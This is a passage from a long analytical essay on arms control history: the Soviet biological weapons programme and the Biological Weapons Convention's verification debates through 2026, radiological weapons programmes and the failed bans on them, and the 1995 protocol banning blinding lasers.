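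Western governments learned how large the programme was only from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. The United States and Britain protested to Moscow in March 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or senior officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the programme. Gorbachev denied that it existed. Documents from the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, show that he knew about it. They also show that since 1986 Soviet officials had discussed destroying the weapons stocks while keeping the rest of the programme. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal papers in which the leadership debated how to maintain the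 cover-up.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it shut down. That year Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second most senior scientist, left for the United States. American and British officials concluded that the work was continuing, and in September they persuaded Russia to sign a trilateral statement promising access to its military laboratories.

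Western teams visited civilian sites in Russia, and Russian teams made return visits, but the talks on military sites stalled and ended in 1996. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators and Yeltsin, who took little interest despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. Money was more effective than the agreement. American and European programmes paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and the donors gained enough access to satisfy themselves that the work there was legitimate. The Ministry of Defence kept its three main laboratories closed. After Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and claimed that all Soviet work had been defensive.

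### Why the Soviet Union broke the treaty

Zilinskas reports that one faction in the Soviet defence ministry thought the biological weapons programme was ineffective, and unnecessary now that the country had a strong nuclear arsenal. American officials who made the same argument prevailed within a few months, but the Soviet faction lost.

One reason for the expansion was the promise of genetic engineering. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, argued that new techniques could produce better weapons than nature had, and that the Pentagon would probably use them. This answered the sceptics, since the new weapons might not share the failings of the old ones. The Soviet armed forces also habitually copied Western military technology. But in 1971 the promise was only a forecast, because scientists did not publish the first successful joining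 of DNA from different organisms until 1972.

The people making the forecast also stood to gain from it. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to rebuild it. Former colleagues told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had little personal interest in weapons. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he explained that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military's biological programme since the 1950s and wanted to keep it. Under Leonid Brezhnev, the Politburo left most decisions about weapons to the armed forces. The Soviet Union therefore had nothing like Kissinger's review, in which the Joint Chiefs had to defend biological weapons in front of diplomats and independent scientists.

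Soviet officials may also have believed that the United States was cheating. At mandatory briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told Biopreparat scientists that the United States was still working on offensive weapons. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

The United States had itself encouraged this suspicion. Leitenberg describes an operation by the FBI and the US Army to mislead Soviet intelligence about American weapons research. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept passing messages that the United States had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

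It is disputed whether the messages had any effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the joint history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas calls the operation "a horrendous mistake" and suggests that it may have strengthened an existing belief that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it had not influenced the decision. He also notes that the Central Committee papers he saw never mention it, but this proves little because they date from 1986 to 1992. It is more telling that Soviet intelligence apparently never found a site for the supposed American work. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the Americans had stopped. The belief in American cheating probably did more to win over doubters and motivate scientists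 than to start the programme.

Soviet leaders could sign the convention and still have the weapons because, with no inspectors, the risk of detection was low. Signing also helped them diplomatically, since Brezhnev was seeking better relations with the United States and a refusal would have attracted attention. The low risk of detection does not explain why they wanted the weapons, however. Zilinskas points out that a state cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having. A wish to deter an American biological attack is therefore a poor explanation for the programme, and Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff valued surprise instead.

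The most convincing explanation for the Soviet expansion involves both the new biology and the interests of the people promoting it. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov persuaded Soviet leaders, who rarely questioned their generals, that the weapons would soon be worth having. The American and Soviet decisions were therefore both based on judgements about military usefulness, though the Soviet judgement came from people with a stake in the decision.

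### States that kept the treaty

Most parties to the convention have never had biological weapons. Britain had already given up its own, and the United States was destroying its stocks while diplomats finished the text. These states would have behaved the same way without the treaty, so, by the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, their compliance is little evidence of its effect.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration formally told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. The administration was also rearming, and it later persuaded Congress to restart production of chemical weapons, which no treaty then prohibited, but it did not restart production of biological weapons. If American restraint had depended on reciprocity, it should have ended once the United States was convinced that the Soviet Union was cheating. The convention may explain why the restraint lasted,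 but so may the armed forces' long-standing preference for gas over biological weapons, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

The convention did make the American decision more durable. Nixon had acted by executive order, which a later president could have revoked quietly. After ratification, a president who wanted the weapons back would have had to withdraw from the treaty or break it. The convention also requires parties to apply the ban at home, and in 1990 the United States made it a federal crime to develop or possess biological weapons.

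The treaty may have had its greatest effect on states that were never seriously tempted to build biological weapons. CBW Events (2026), which publishes reports on the convention's meetings, credits it with a major part in preventing the wide spread of these weapons that many commentators had feared. At the end of 2024 the convention had 186 parties, many of which could have built a simple programme. The claim is plausible but difficult to prove, because a government that never considered a programme leaves no record of why.

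### The attempt to add verification

Since 1987 the parties have exchanged annual reports on topics such as their defensive research, but nobody checks them. Yeltsin's admission made this look inadequate, and in 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add verification. The chairman's 2001 draft would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories and to accept visits to them. It also provided for investigations when one party suspected another of a violation, and for a permanent organisation to run the system.

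In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that redrafting could not fix it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch or deter a determined cheat, because so much legitimate biology looks like weapons work. The visits could also expose American biodefence secrets and drug companies' commercial secrets, and Washington feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on sensitive equipment. Many other governments, including American allies, had been ready to accept the draft as better than nothing.

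That September the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running secret defensive projects, some of which tested the limits of what the convention allows. Critics concluded that the United States did not want to explain such work to inspectors. Even if they were right, that would not refute Mahley's argument about dual-use research, because a foreign government that discovered the projects would have struggled to tell whether they were defensive.

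Iraq's case suggests that inspectors can find a biological programme if they have enough power. Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it when it built biological weapons in the 1980s. After its defeat in 1991, the Security Council gave UN inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country and demand its records. They found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme. This is how the convention's wording about justified quantities was supposed to work, but the admission took four years, and defeat had left Iraq little choice about letting inspectors in. The 2001 draft would have given its inspectors much less power.

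But the protocol might have caused the Soviet Union more trouble than Mahley's argument implies. Dozens of sites and tens of thousands of employees are hard to hide from routine visits, and a defector could have contradicted any false declaration. The protocol would have been much less useful against a small programme in one or two laboratories.

### The talks in 2025 and 2026

Verification was almost off the agenda for two decades. In 2022 the parties to the convention set up a working group to strengthen it, and CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among the group's seven topics. The group was supposed to finish in December 2025 but failed to agree on a report. The annual meeting of the parties that followed lasted only a day because Russia blocked the agenda.

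In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, does not expect AI to solve the verification problem, but thinks other governments should take advantage of this rare sign of American interest.

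The administration published no plan. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an account by a disarmament specialist who attends the meetings, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva that December and mostly listed general uses for AI. These included helping states fill in their annual reports, flagging worrying research and watching supply chains. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, said that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures" but did not explain how. When he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he called for new thinking and did not mention AI. In March 2026 he told senators that the government wanted such a system "in the very near term" (DiNanno, 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*).

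AI could plausibly help analysts compare scientific papers, purchases and satellite images with what governments declare. It would not get inspectors into closed military laboratories, and the trilateral talks failed to secure that access. If AI analysis raised suspicions about a site, inspectors would still need a procedure for visiting it, and the parties have not agreed on one since they began discussing verification in the 1990s.

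The working group met three times in 2026 and made modest progress in the February session. By the end of August, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Much of the text concerns two new bodies, one to review developments in science and one to organise international assistance. Delegates were still settling what future discussions of verification might cover, so even a successful outcome would only start another negotiation. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

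The tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to acquire, and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). The next review conference is due in 2027.

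### Judging compliance from outside

Without inspectors, governments have to rely on their own intelligence. In April 2025 the US State Department (2025) published its findings on four parties:

| State | American finding | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the convention | It took over the Soviet programme, has not shown that it dismantled it, and is renovating a closed military institute |
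| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the convention | It has the means to produce agents and has filed no annual report since 1990 |
| China | Raises concerns about compliance | Its military institutes study toxins, and it has never declared the programme it is thought to have had until at least the late 1980s |
| Iran | Raises concerns about compliance | Institutions with military links carry out dual-use research, and its few annual reports were incomplete |

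These judgements are hard to make. The State Department admits that it has difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from work the convention would forbid. Even on Russia, the public report gives conclusions but little of the evidence behind them, and Russia denies the charge.

Intelligence has also been wrong. Western agencies badly underestimated the Soviet programme until Pasechnik defected, and in 2003 the United States wrongly told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Accusations can also be politically motivated. In 2022 Russia made the only formal complaint to the Security Council in the convention's history. The complaint relied on false claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected it.

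An unverified treaty can still influence governments that care about the law or their reputation. The convention turned Nixon's policy into a lasting obligation and gave Western leaders legal grounds for pressing Gorbachev and Yeltsin. It also forced the Soviet Union to hide its weapons, which made them useless as a deterrent. But members of an unverified treaty cannot be sure that a rival is complying when a weapons laboratory looks much like a medical one. That mattered little to the United States, which had already decided to give up the weapons, but a state that felt it had to match a rival's programme would have had good reason to distrust the convention.

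## Radiological weapons: tested by several states and dropped without a treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union both gave up radiological weapons without a treaty, although the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. Several other governments have looked into radiological weapons since the 1940s, but there is no evidence that any state has issued them to its forces.

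A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which destroys mainly through blast and heat, it relies on radiation alone. It leaves buildings standing, and people who get out quickly may escape serious harm. Some planners hoped to kill large numbers of people with it. Others wanted to make ground too dangerous for an enemy to occupy, which soldiers call area denial.

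Most writing on radiological weapons since the attacks of 11 September 2001 has dealt with terrorists and "dirty bombs". Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter of the Middlebury Institute in California instead studied states, comparing the American and Soviet programmes in a 2020 paper. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2020), part of the same institute, counts three states that tested the weapons in its summary of that paper. *Death Dust*, a later book by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, also covers Britain, Egypt and Iraq.

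### The American and Soviet programmes

In May 1941, a magazine published Robert Heinlein's story about a war fought with radioactive dust. In Kaplan's *Death Dust*, an interview about the 2020 study, the researchers recount that an American government committee on uranium listed three military uses of atomic fission that same month. The first was radioactive material dropped from aircraft, followed by ship engines and bombs.

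The early supporters were scientists, including the physicists Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, according to *A weapon too far*, King's (2022) history of the British programme. During the war, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, worried that Germany might lay a radioactive barrier across the invasion routes into Normandy, and the Allies planned how to detect one and treat the casualties. Germany had no working reactor, and Allied investigators later found that it had taken little interest in radiological weapons.

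American work continued after the war and went as far as field tests. Defence officials thought the weapons might be more valuable than chemical ones. According to King, the army's Chemical Corps had designed a large cluster bomb by the end of 1953, and planners intended to first drop leaflets telling civilians to leave. The programme ended in about 1954.

Potter and colleagues give several reasons. The scientists had won over the military's technical branches but not the armed services as a whole, Congress or the White House, and nobody had found a mission that clearly needed the weapon. Only one American reactor could make the material the designers had chosen, and the government prioritised plutonium for nuclear bombs. The supporters also did not point to a Soviet threat, partly because American intelligence did not know that the Soviet Union had its own programme.

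Soviet intelligence was much better informed. Bidgood says in The International Security Podcast's *The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons* (2021) that in 1941 Soviet officials rebuffed scientists who proposed using the poisonous effects of fission. The officials changed their minds after learning that the Americans were interested, and from 1947 the Soviet Union pursued the weapons for about a decade. Its prototype tests harmed the people who carried them out. Some of those involved also advised on *Silver Dust*, a 1953 film that accused the United States of testing radioactive dust on innocent civilians.

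The Soviet programme had faded out by about 1958. Its senior supporters had died or retired, the American programme had stopped, and chemical and nuclear weapons were competing for the same resources. Potter and colleagues also mention bureaucratic resistance to new weapons and, to a lesser extent, concern for health and safety.

### Britain's scientists turn the weapon down

In 1943, officials in Britain's atomic bomb project saw the slow effects of radiation as an advantage. They thought an attack could empty an industrial city without killing many residents, if the residents detected the radiation and left in time. King observes that the officials gave little attention to what would happen to those people later.

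In February 1949, William Marley, a physicist at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, wrote the report that shaped British policy. He warned that the material would be dangerous to the people who prepared and delivered it, and that much of it would decay in storage. He also warned that many survivors would die of bone cancer over the following years, which would "probably prove to be a serious political embarrassment". John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, judged radioactive dust "about as effective as mustard gas". The discovery of nerve agents had left mustard gas near the bottom of Britain's chemical arsenal. In a second report in 1951, Marley concluded that the weapons had no useful military role.

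The War Office and the Air Ministry asked for another look at radiological weapons in 1952, encouraged by the American work. A working party found the following year that British reactors could never make enough material to contaminate more than a very small area, and that trying to make more would take resources from nuclear weapons. In November 1953 the Chiefs of Staff decided that Britain should devote "no effort" to developing radiological weapons. Officials reviewed the decision in 1955 and saw no reason to change it, since the Americans had spent millions of dollars and still had nothing ready for use.

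Britain's scientists repeatedly advised against the weapon, though the military departments kept asking about it. King argues that this difference of opinion among scientists is one of the main reasons Britain never went as far as the United States, but acknowledges that greater American resources also mattered.

### Egypt and Iraq

The evidence on Egypt is thin. In the early 1960s President Gamal Abdel Nasser's government recruited German scientists to build missiles and other weapons. Otto Joklik, a former German army officer and self-proclaimed arms merchant, told Swiss investigators of an Egyptian project to make radiological artillery shells. Joklik was probably working for Israeli intelligence, and American officials doubted the story. Potter and colleagues think Egypt did have a rudimentary, short-lived programme, which was intended to answer Israel's nuclear work and relied almost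 entirely on foreign help.

The evidence for the Iraqi programme is much stronger. UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had built and tested three prototypes in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iran. The programme's main supporter was Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran the country's military industries. Iraq abandoned the project because of technical and political obstacles.

### Why the programmes failed

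| State | Main period of work | Tested a weapon? | Had chemical weapons? | Had nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1941 to about 1954 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1945 |
| Soviet Union | 1947 to about 1958 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1949 |
| Britain | 1940 to 1953 | No | Yes | Yes, from 1952 |
| Egypt | Early 1960s | No evidence of a test | Yes | No |
| Iraq | Mid-1980s | Yes | Yes | No |

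Meyer, Bidgood and Potter suggest that the superpowers lost interest in radiological weapons once they had strong nuclear arsenals. This explains only part of the pattern. The United States already had atomic bombs when it began testing radiological weapons, and Egypt and Iraq gave up radiological weapons without ever having nuclear ones. Potter and colleagues themselves say that Egypt's decision had nothing to do with progress towards a nuclear weapon. In Britain, Marley and Cockcroft advised against radiological weapons more than three years before the country's first nuclear test.

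Chemical weapons are the more consistent substitute, since all five states had them. Like radiological weapons, gas could keep an enemy off a piece of ground, but it was easier to store and safer to handle. Nuclear weapons competed with radiological weapons for the same reactors, so much of what the United States and Britain would have given up to make a radiological weapon was plutonium.

The weapons also performed poorly. Bidgood says neither the American nor the Soviet designs spread their material as intended. A state that used such a weapon had to protect its own workers and crews from it, and might be unable to enter the contaminated ground.

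The loss of individual champions explains the end of these programmes less well than these problems do. It fits the Soviet case well, but the American programme never had supporters at the top of government, and Kamel stayed powerful in Iraq until he defected in 1995. Champions can keep a doubtful weapons programme going for some years, and the promoters of Soviet biological weapons did so for much longer. Their departure is most likely to end a programme that has produced few results.

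### The draft ban of 1979

A UN commission classed "radioactive material weapons" as weapons of mass destruction in 1948, but governments were slow to act. When the Netherlands raised the subject at the Geneva disarmament conference in 1970, the delegates agreed that radiological warfare seemed to have little practical significance (UNIDIR's *New types and systems of WMD* (2023)).

In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted a joint proposal in Geneva to ban the development, production, stockpiling and use of radiological weapons, according to the record of the Committee on Disarmament. Both governments had dropped their own programmes more than twenty years earlier, so they had little to lose. Kucharski, Bidgood and Warnke explain in *Negotiating Draft Radiological Weapons Convention* that the two governments wanted to stop other states from acquiring the weapons, and that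 success would help more ambitious arms control talks.

The same two governments had turned a joint draft on environmental warfare into a signed treaty in less than two years. The talks on radiological weapons went on until 1992 and produced no treaty. The European Leadership Network partly blames disputes over the treaty's scope and definitions. Sweden, for example, wanted it to forbid attacks on nuclear power stations, which can also spread radioactive material. Any definition also had to separate radiological weapons from nuclear ones. States without nuclear weapons were reluctant to spend years banning a weapon nobody had while the nuclear powers kept their nuclear weapons. So a weapon's low value can make its former developers willing to ban it, but it also gives other governments little reason to compromise.

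### The United Nations from 2023 to 2026

The United States revived the issue in 2023 with a draft resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The draft called on states not to develop, produce, stockpile or use radiological weapons, but asked the Conference on Disarmament, as the Geneva body is now called, to negotiate a treaty only against their use. Supporters argued that a narrower treaty would be easier to agree on. Iran proposed extending the treaty to development, production and stockpiling, as the joint proposal of 1979 had done, and lost by 60 votes to 15, with 78 abstentions.

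The committee then approved the American text by 159 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Chair, Concluding Session, Says World without Bedrock Treaties Banning Weapons*. Russia voted against it, although the Soviet Union had co-written the 1979 proposal. Egypt abstained. Its delegate said that radiological weapons had no agreed definition and that nobody had ever used them in battle, and found it hard to give them priority while the nuclear powers refused to ban the use of nuclear weapons.

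No negotiations followed. In 2025 the Conference on Disarmament assigned the topic of radiological weapons to a discussion group that also had to cover other new weapons, a general programme of disarmament and openness about armaments (Conference on Disarmament, 2025). That autumn the General Assembly's First Committee considered more than 60 draft resolutions, none of them devoted to radiological weapons, according to the list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will (2025).

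Radiological weapons stayed on the Conference on Disarmament's *Agenda for the 2026 session*. In the debate on 11 August 2026, Iran's deputy representative, Dehghani (2026), again asked for a ban covering the weapons' whole life cycle and compared attacks on peaceful nuclear sites to radiological warfare. The European Union's *Statement on New types of weapons of mass destruction, Transparency in Armaments* (2026), delivered the same day, discussed chemical and biological weapons and military AI but did not mention radiological weapons. Pakistan, which held the presidency at the end of the session, blamed the Conference's long deadlock on disagreement among its members, not on its rules (Associated Press of Pakistan, *International security environment deteriorated markedly*, 2026).

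### Utility and cost without a treaty or a strong norm

States gave up radiological weapons almost entirely because the weapons were expensive and of little use. No treaty required this. Fear of retaliation cannot have restrained the Americans, who did not know of the Soviet programme, and the Soviet Union started its programme because it knew of the American one.

King gives some weight to moral and public aversion, and Marley clearly expected an outcry over the cancers. But British public alarm about radiation rose sharply only from about 1955, after the Chiefs of Staff had made their decision. In the United States, critics called the weapons insidious and compared them to gas, while supporters replied that civilians could be warned to leave. Bidgood thinks this debate stayed limited because no armed force ever decided how to use the weapon. Aversion may have added to the reasons for stopping,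 but little suggests it would have stopped a weapon the generals wanted.

The restraint has nevertheless lasted for about seventy years. Five very different governments took an interest in radiological weapons and then gave up on them. Some of their reasons are likely to persist, since radioactive material will always endanger the people who handle it.

Other reasons depended on the time and place. Reactors were scarce in the early nuclear age. All five governments could also use poison gas instead, which the Chemical Weapons Convention now bans for almost every state. A government that obeyed the convention and had no nuclear weapons would therefore have fewer alternatives to radiological weapons. It might still reject them, but the American and British studies of the 1950s would not settle the question.

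The secrecy of the early programmes also limited what other states could learn from them. Egypt and Iraq took up the idea after the great powers had dropped it, and each had to discover the difficulties for itself. A rival's interest could also restart a programme. Bidgood says nobody can know what the United States would have done if it had discovered the Soviet tests, so American restraint may have been partly due to poor intelligence.

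Russia has returned to a related idea, as it has to the nuclear-powered cruise missile. Many analysts believe that Poseidon, its nuclear-powered torpedo, may carry a warhead built to increase radioactive fallout. Such a warhead would need a nuclear explosion, so it is not strictly a radiological weapon, and the draft treaty of 1979 would probably not have covered it. But it suggests that some military planners still see a use for contaminating territory. If another state decided to build a true radiological weapon, no specific treaty would forbid it and no inspectors would be assigned to look for it. Bidgood warns that outsiders might not notice, because the work can use the same facilities as a nuclear or chemical programme.

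## Blinding lasers: banned before armies relied on them

In October 1995, governments banned lasers designed to blind people, although the US Army had just ordered its first batch of a rifle-mounted laser that could cause blindness. By contrast, they never agreed on a treaty against radiological weapons, which no army wanted.

Armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets for guided weapons, and these lasers could accidentally injure eyes. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a small point on the retina, which makes a laser beam about 100,000 times more intense, and no treatment can reverse the damage. Binoculars and gunsights increase the danger because they gather more light.

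### What armies had by 1995

Militaries became interested in small laser weapons in the early 1970s. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) identified ten American programmes, most of them unknown to the public. The group's *Blinding Laser Weapons*, published later that year, listed Russia, China, France, Britain, Israel, Germany and Ukraine as other states with reported programmes. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million without fully fielding any of these weapons.

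| Weapon | State | Description | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Dazzle Sight | Britain | Carried on warships in the early 1980s to dazzle pilots | Britain withdrew it |
| C-CLAW | United States | For tanks and helicopters | The Army cancelled it in December 1983 |
| Stingray | United States | Mounted on an armoured vehicle; first prototype in 1986 | The Army sent two to the Gulf War but did not use them |
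| Dazer | United States | Shoulder-fired; tested around 1989 | Special forces had withdrawn it by September 1995 |
| Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) | United States | Mounted on a rifle; weighed 42 pounds | The Pentagon cancelled it in October 1995 |
| ZM-87 | China | Mounted on a tripod; on sale in spring 1995 | The maker apparently took it off the market |

The US Army said its lasers were for disabling enemy optics. A laser can overload electronic optics, but binoculars have no electronics, so the beam passes through the lenses and burns the eye behind them. In 1994 the Army's own lawyers wrote that the LCMS might permanently blind someone using such optics at 1,000 metres or less.

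Soldiers may also have blinded people with lasers made for other purposes. In 1987 the CIA alleged that Soviet forces had deliberately used lasers to blind Chinese troops in 1969 and, later, fighters in Afghanistan. The details are still classified. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* concludes that Soviet troops in Afghanistan probably used ordinary range-finders.

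### From the Red Cross to the weapons convention

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and took part in the later negotiations.

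The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so experts at one meeting compared blindness with other war wounds. Most wounded soldiers recover, and an artificial limb can restore some of a lost limb's function, but nothing replaces sight. The experts disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding, but most recommended a new protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols for particular weapons.

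The opportunity for a ban came in 1993, when France requested a conference to review the convention, mainly to tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden pressed the other governments until they left room for new protocols. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol on lasers, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate argued that the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. The conference was likely to work by consensus, so this objection alone could have stopped the protocol.

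### Why Washington changed its mind

That spring the Chinese company Norinco showed the ZM-87 at an arms fair in the Philippines, with a leaflet advertising its ability to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Blinding lasers no longer looked distant or limited to a few rich armies. In May, Human Rights Watch published its list of American programmes, which helped prompt a high-level review in the Pentagon. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress urged Secretary of Defense William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding.

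Perry found that few senior officers considered blinding useful or appropriate. On 1 September he announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support a treaty against them. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

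The Pentagon had approved the LCMS contract only the day before. The Army insisted that the new policy did not affect the weapon. Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden* (1995) quotes its spokesman as saying, "The system is not designed to blind individuals," though he conceded that it could. Perry's deputy disagreed, and on 5 October the Army received an order to stop. It had spent $23 million. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, the Pentagon's spokesman said that the civilian leadership saw little real value in the weapon and that its backpack was too heavy for the soldier to carry anything else.

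The LCMS is the only programme that the Pentagon clearly cancelled because of the new policy. A spokesman for the special forces said they had withdrawn Dazer earlier and for other reasons. Human Rights Watch reported in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) that the Pentagon had dropped several programmes since 1995, but it suspected that the Pentagon was reworking others, including the LCMS, as dazzlers, which are meant to blind only temporarily.

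### The wording of Article 1

Delegates in Vienna finished the text of the ban in less than two weeks, and the conference adopted it as Protocol IV on 13 October 1995. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids parties to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", and each quoted phrase narrows the ban.

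**"Specifically designed"** refers to the weapon's purpose. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and Britain would have preferred "primarily". The American delegates said the word also covered a weapon for which blinding was one of several functions, and the ICRC persuaded the others to write this into the article. A state therefore cannot make a blinding laser lawful by adding a second function, but it can still claim that blinding is a side effect rather than a function.

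**"Permanent blindness"** excludes dazzling. Article 4 defines it as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what most people can see from 200. John Marshall, an eye specialist, told delegates that this was the wrong test because it measures blur, like that caused by cataracts, while a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations still wanted a number so that they could tell whether a state had broken the rule, and one said its weapons designers needed it too. Because the test uses both eyes, a soldier who lost the sight of one would probably not count as blind.

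In Article 1, "unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The United States wanted the phrase to protect lasers aimed at optical equipment. Taken literally, the phrase excludes from the ban a weapon designed to blind only people who are looking through binoculars or gunsights. Article 3 also exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate use, including use against optics. Doswald-Beck argues that this cannot excuse firing at someone with binoculars, since the laser does nothing to the binoculars and its only purpose is to blind the person. This reading of Article 3 is convincing, but it does not close the gap in Article 1.

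States may not "employ" these weapons or transfer them to anyone, but they may develop, make and store them. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four refused, arguing that such a ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

Range-finders, target designators, dazzlers and lasers that jam or destroy sensors remain legal. Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions", such as training, to avoid blinding people with them. An earlier draft would have forbidden soldiers to blind people with any laser. Britain and the United States objected that a soldier might face war crimes charges for an accident with a range-finder, so the final text places the duty on states rather than on soldiers.

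### Why governments accepted the ban

People expressed horror at blinding before there was a ban. In the 1980s an American official said the effect of Soviet lasers on morale would be "horrendous". A military psychiatrist told the ICRC's experts that soldiers dreaded eye injuries more than any other. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that when marines took experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, their commander prohibited using them to dazzle people. But Army lawyers had twice concluded that deliberate blinding was lawful. Horror also cannot explain why the ban distinguishes between blinding a soldier through a gunsight and blinding one without it, since the injury is the same.

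The weapons' low military utility better explains why the armed forces gave way. Some of the evidence predates the Pentagon's change of policy. The Army dropped C-CLAW in 1983 because it was too heavy, according to Human Rights Watch, or because it ranked too low among research projects, according to NZPA-AP's *Blinding-ray cancelled*. Soldiers who tested the LCMS in 1994 complained about its weight. In July 1995 the Army admitted that it had not worked out tactics for laser weapons. A gunner would also have had trouble telling whether the beam had hit anything. Human Rights Watch collected much of this evidence while campaigning for a ban, but some of it comes from Army statements.

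Even so, the Army wanted about 2,500 of the weapons. The programme ended five weeks after the Pentagon approved the contract. The weapon had not become heavier in that time, so its weight does not explain the timing. The public campaign is the best explanation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* cites an analyst who blamed the programme's end on the public stigma of laser weapons. The treaty's wording cannot be the reason, because the Army could have argued that a weapon aimed at optics remained legal.

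The United States also had something to gain from a ban. Its troops depended heavily on optical equipment, and the Marine Corps warned that enemy lasers could stop them from even looking towards the enemy. Rifle-sized laser weapons would probably spread quickly, which the Pentagon said it hoped to prevent.

Scharre and Lamberth give much of the credit to legal substitutes, because armies can still use dazzlers to incapacitate an enemy briefly. But Marshall and other specialists warned that a laser strong enough to dazzle at long range would blind someone closer to it, so the same device can be both the legal substitute and the banned weapon.

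The negotiations provide the clearest evidence that dependence mattered. Range-finders and designators can also blind, but Britain and the United States defended them because their forces used them all the time. Governments exempted these devices and gave up lasers designed to blind, which no army relied on. The same conference failed to agree on new limits for landmines, which armies already had in large numbers. This supports Lamberth and Scharre's point about early bans. But a government asked to ban a weapon early may not know what it is giving up. In this case, two decades of disappointing research had reduced that uncertainty.

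### Compliance and the spread of lasers

The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998. The ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed in battle (Acronym Institute, *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998). It has at least 109 parties, according to the United Nations. The United States promised to comply straight away but did not ratify it until 2009. Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that no state had fielded permanently blinding lasers, although many armed forces could have built them.

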